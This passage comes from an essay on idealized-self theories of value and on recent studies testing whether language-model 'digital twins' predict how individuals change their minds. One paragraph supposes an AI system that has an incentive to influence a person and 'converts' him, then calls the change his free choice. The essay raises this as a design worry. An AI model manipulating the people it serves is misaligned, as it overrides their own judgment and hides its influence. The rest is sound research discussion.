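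He supports this with a puzzle about the idealized person. Suppose someone believes that they should do whatever they would do with full information, and then they get full information. If they ask what they should do, the theory's answer is whatever they would do in exactly their situation. But they would try to do what they should, which returns them to the first question, and this can repeat forever unless they simply decide. A designer can conclude that the system must ask the simulated Ruth what she wants, not what an informed Ruth would want, because she is already the informed Ruth and has no further advisor to consult.

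On this view, idealized selves are still worth consulting. Carlsmith often imagines a ghost version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time, see other people's lives vividly and replay events with changes. The ghost is easier to trust because it isn't much cleverer than he is. He can also imagine letting it copy itself, found a civilization and enlarge its mind. He would be inclined to defer to the early results, but as the ghosts became harder to understand, he would increasingly be choosing whether to share their values rather than discovering that they were already his.

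Even describing the modest ghost involves a choice about what it would value. Carlsmith expects his ghost to care less about his status because it would see how small his own life is among so many. Wei Dai asked why an idealized self should care less about status when the actual person does care about it, and saw nothing that required this. Another person's ghost might use the same broad perspective to plan a more impressive career.

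Carlsmith's view seems more convincing than the theories he criticises for someone who is alive and able to answer, but it fits a template less well. While Ruth is alive, she can decide to trust an informed copy of herself, watch what it recommends and later change her mind. If the system acts on the copy's recommendations when she can't be consulted, she has chosen to trust the copy only if she did so beforehand. And if the system lets her withdraw her trust at any time, it regains an incentive to influence her. Once the system had converted Bob, he would withdraw his trust from the record of his earlier self, and the system could call this his free choice.

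Wei Dai suggested treating the idealizing view as a provisional theory, to be replaced when people understand morality better. He compared it with the claim that people should believe whatever their idealized selves would believe about mathematics. Nobody needs that theory now that mathematicians have more direct accounts of what they are doing, but it might have been a useful stopgap when people were more confused.

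Carlsmith had once thought, similarly, that idealizing seemed safe under three different views of value. If there are independent truths about value that reflection can reach, idealizing is a way to find them. If reflection can't reach them, idealizing was still the best anyone could have done. And if values depend on idealized attitudes, idealizing gives the right answer by definition. He became less confident in this argument because it assumes people already have an idealization procedure to follow.

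A provisional theory still suits a designer better than a final one. It justifies using the simulated Ruth for now, while keeping her recommendations reversible and her rules for reflection open to challenge. But the system also has to be built to allow revision, because if it acts once on the readout and closes off the alternatives, the theory becomes final in practice.

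## 2024 to 2026: Tests of whether models of people predict how they change their minds

A designer needs to know whether the simulated Ruth answers as the real Ruth would, even if the designer consults her only provisionally. Since 2024, researchers have built language-model simulations of individual people, often called digital twins, and compared their answers with those of the real people. Most of these comparisons test what someone already thinks, which is R(s₀) in the notation of the first section. That is all a frozen verdict requires, but a frozen disposition also requires U. A model could predict exactly what Ruth thinks of convents today and still be unable to predict what she would think after a month in one.

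### Reproducing the answers people give now

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a social survey as that person would. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, because a model can't reasonably be expected to predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat them. In the original version of the study, the simulations predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants repeated them two weeks later.

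*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, led to a similar figure. Participants repeated their own answers with about 82% accuracy. Their digital twins, language models that simulate each participant, scored 72%, which is 88% of the participants' own accuracy.

These ratios look more impressive than they are. In the latest version of the interview study, people repeated their own survey answers 79.5% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer, which requires no information about the individual, would have given the right answer 59.3% of the time, or 75% as often as people repeated their own answers.

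Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore compared twins with simpler predictors. They invited people from the *Twin-2K-500* sample back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article. The table shows their results alongside those of the interview study, which Park and colleagues have since rerun with a newer model.

| What the predictor uses | Park and colleagues: same survey answer | Peng and colleagues: closeness to the answer |
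|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 62.9% |
| No personal information | 59.3% (most common answer) | 73.4% (language model alone) |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 74.6% |
| The full personal record | 72.8% | 74.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | – |

The columns use different measures, so numbers can only be compared within a column. In the second column, a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 still scores 83%.

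In the first column, an interview and a set of survey answers close about two thirds of the gap between predictions from demographic facts and the person's own consistency. In the second, the answers to more than 500 questions add almost nothing to 14 demographic facts. They help a little in predicting how people differ from one another, raising the correlation between twins and people from 0.145 to 0.197, but even the higher correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

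The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. Park's survey asks about politics, religion and family, which people also tend to discuss in interviews about their lives, although the researchers removed questions that overlapped too closely. When the same people played economic games for real money, the fuller record didn't improve predictions of how they played. A personal record seems to help most with predicting attitudes close to the ones it already contains. This is a problem for a designer, who needs the simulated Ruth mainly for questions that her record doesn't cover.

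Predicting how a person would respond to new information requires a twin to extrapolate even further from its record of that person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which also tests twins from this dataset, cautions that success on past experiments doesn't show that twins would predict responses to future interventions.

### Predicting who changes their mind

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing U for individual people. The researchers asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Each person then read three Reddit comments on each topic and answered again. Six language models received each person's details and starting view, along with the comments that person had read, and predicted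 the new view on a five-point scale. The models' average errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points.

Some models predicted the group's average much more accurately than they predicted individuals. GPT-5-Mini's average prediction was within about 0.01 points of the people's average because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but its average error for an individual was 0.82 points.

Even an error of 0.64 may be no better than predicting that nobody changes their view, since that prediction would have been exactly right for the many participants who kept theirs.

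Overall accuracy can also hide a useful prediction. Suppose 100 people say whether euthanasia can be justified, and 20 change their answer after reading the same material. A forecast that nobody will change is right about 80 people. A twin-based forecast lists 25 people as likely to change, and 10 of them do. It is right about only 75 people, the 10 it listed who changed and the 65 it left off who didn't. But 40% of the people it listed changed their answer, compared with 13% of the rest, so the forecast does help identify who will change. Researchers need to score the changers separately to see this.

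A model of revision should also predict which arguments move people. In Pohl's experiment, the models' rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no correlation with the participants' rankings. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, found a similar weakness using a forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit replies that change it. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts and asked eight models to judge each reply. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They did no better or worse on questions of value than on questions of fact.

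People were more likely to credit replies that brought in something new, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also agreed with one another more than with the people, so averaging several models probably wouldn't correct the error. However, the models had only one post from each poster, and a fuller record might have helped.

### Simulated people who are too easy to move

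Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, simulated 341 people who rated political statements, saw other people's ratings and could then revise their own. Most of the 12 models moved towards the group more strongly than the people did. The changes the models predicted for individuals correlated only weakly with the real ones.

In a larger experiment, *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) also found that groups of twins converged more than human groups. The 2,788 human participants discussed controversial topics in groups of four and gave their opinions privately before and after. Training models on the human conversations reduced this excess convergence, even for groups and topics not in the training data, but the models still didn't change their opinions quite as people did.

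Some simulated people change their minds without being given arguments. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested a persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. In one conversation about internet censorship, this persuader moved an ordinary language-model simulation by 89 points on a 100-point scale, while one that gave arguments moved it by less than one point.

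Their own simulator was harder to fool. It stores a person's related beliefs in a Bayesian network, which links them by probabilities, and updates them after each message. A language model then puts the updated beliefs into words. A language-model judge rated the simulator's conversations about as humanlike as those of real people.

But a simulation can seem human and still predict a particular person poorly. In a test based on 76 people and one claim, the network's average error was 0.143 and that of two ordinary simulations was 0.145. Predicting from another participant who had started with similar beliefs gave an error of 0.151. Moore and colleagues treat this as a pilot result because the differences are small. It suggests that the simulators predicted these people about as well as a like-minded stranger would, so they may have captured little of how each person revises their beliefs.

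Some models wrongly predict even the direction in which a group's views change. In 2019, a project called America in One Room brought 526 voters together to read balanced briefings and deliberate, and their hostility towards the opposing party fell by 0.21 on an 11-point scale. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, gave models the voters' profiles and the briefings, but not the discussions. Hostility rose by 0.50 among the voters simulated by GPT-5.1. With three other models, it fell five to seven times as much as it had among the real voters, and with a fifth model it barely changed.

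Wali and Tayyab then gave articles about pasta, gardening and chess to two of the models instead. Hostility fell by 0.75 in both. Much of the change in a simulation can therefore be unrelated to what the simulated person has learned.

Simulated people can respond more to an argument's source than to its content. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, built 498 simulated citizens from survey records of a South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The real panel ended with 59.2% in favour of finishing the reactors, but most of the simulated citizens were opposed in all six models. The researchers also showed the simulated citizens the same opposing argument under different labels. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when it was labelled as their own earlier statement, and far fewer did when it was labelled as another participant's.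 Brandt wanted to exclude this kind of influence from his test.

### What a better test would need

A test of a frozen disposition needs each person's view beforehand, the exact information they receive, their view afterwards, and a prediction that the researchers fix before seeing that final view. Pohl and colleagues had the first three for everyone, but they ran the models after collecting participants' answers. Peng and colleagues registered their studies in advance and used new questions, but they measured people's existing views.

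Fixing the prediction in advance also prevents a model from repeating a result in its training data. When Jang and colleagues asked directly, all six models correctly stated what the Korean panel had recommended. The simulation still did poorly, but having the result in the training data could easily make another simulation look better than it is.

The researchers would also need a comparison group that receives no relevant information. In the interview study, about one in five survey answers changed within two weeks, although no one had tried to change them. Without a comparison group, a twin could get credit for predicting changes that the information did not cause.

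None of these experiments on opinion change gave a model a two-hour interview with a person and then tested how well it predicted that person's revisions. Most of the changes they studied took minutes or days and concerned public issues. A month in a convent might affect Ruth very differently from three Reddit comments, so even a successful short test would be limited evidence about the revisions a designer cares about most.

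### Why the reasons matter

The record itself may be part of the problem. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. They draw on a 2024 critique by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues of the "preferentist" approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent people's values, that rationality means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that matching AI systems to preference data will make them safe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a bare preference leaves out the values and reasons behind it.

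Those reasons affect how people revise their preferences. Suppose Ruth and a friend both prefer joining a certain convent to taking a job in trading, Ruth because she wants silence and her friend because she wants to pray with others. They then learn that the convent lies under a flight path. Ruth may well change her mind, while her friend has little reason to. Their recorded preferences were identical, so no one could have predicted the difference from those preferences alone.

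*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which Zhi-Xuan co-wrote, proposes richer models of value that distinguish lasting values from passing wants and can be applied to new situations. A designer following this proposal would record what Ruth hopes to find in the convent as well as how she ranks it.

Recording people's reasons may not be enough. The twins in *DEBATE* received each person's written justification for their starting opinion, and they still converged too much. People sometimes invent reasons, like the men who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had actually rejected. A useful experiment would give one model only people's choices and another both their choices and their reasons, then compare how well the two predict who changes their mind after learning something new.

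### Would people listen?

A good model of how Ruth revises her values is of limited use as an advisor if she doesn't want its advice. Rosati argued that an ideal advisor has authority only if its standpoint addresses the person's own concerns. In November 2026, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues published *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, an experiment on the related question of whether people prefer an AI advisor that shares their decision or one that shares their reasons.

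They gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, followed by eight dilemmas that each set two values against each other. For example, someone who values kindness above achievement has to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing a presentation. The researchers assumed that this person favours the party. Three advisors then offered different combinations:

- One matched both the decision and the reasons. It recommended the party because being there shows care.
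- Another matched only the decision. It recommended the party because going would strengthen the person's reputation.
- The last matched only the reasons. It recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

People chose to ask the reasons-only advisor 40% of the time, the one that matched both their reasons and their decision 31%, and the decision-only advisor 29%. They favoured an argument for the other option based on a value they held, perhaps because they wanted to hear an alternative. The fairest test of whether people want advisors who share their values compares the two advisors who recommended the same option for different reasons. The gap between those two was less than two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

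Another explanation is possible. The researchers inferred each person's decision from the questionnaire, and someone who values kindness might still have preferred to stay at home. For that person, the "reasons-only" advisor would have matched the decision too.

The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone accepted advice or reconsidered a decision. The results show which advisor people would like to ask, a weaker form of trust. None of the advisors was a better-informed version of the participant, so we can't infer from the results whether Greta would listen to a more empathetic Greta.

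Participants were more cautious about giving an advisor control. They considered new tasks, such as handling an apology or screening job applicants, and could refuse all three advisors. They refused in 12% of cases when they would only consult the advisor, in 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and in 38% when it would act for them. The consulting and acting questions used the same six tasks, so the tasks can't explain the difference between 12% and 38%, but the drafting question used different situations. Among people who chose an advisor for these tasks, none of the three was clearly preferred.

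These choices were hypothetical, and people might behave differently with a real assistant that saved them time. But a shared standpoint wasn't enough for many of them to hand over control. People with the strongest value priorities refused to let an advisor draft for them 41% of the time, compared with 16% for those with the weakest, though a designer might have expected them to gain most from a system built around their values.
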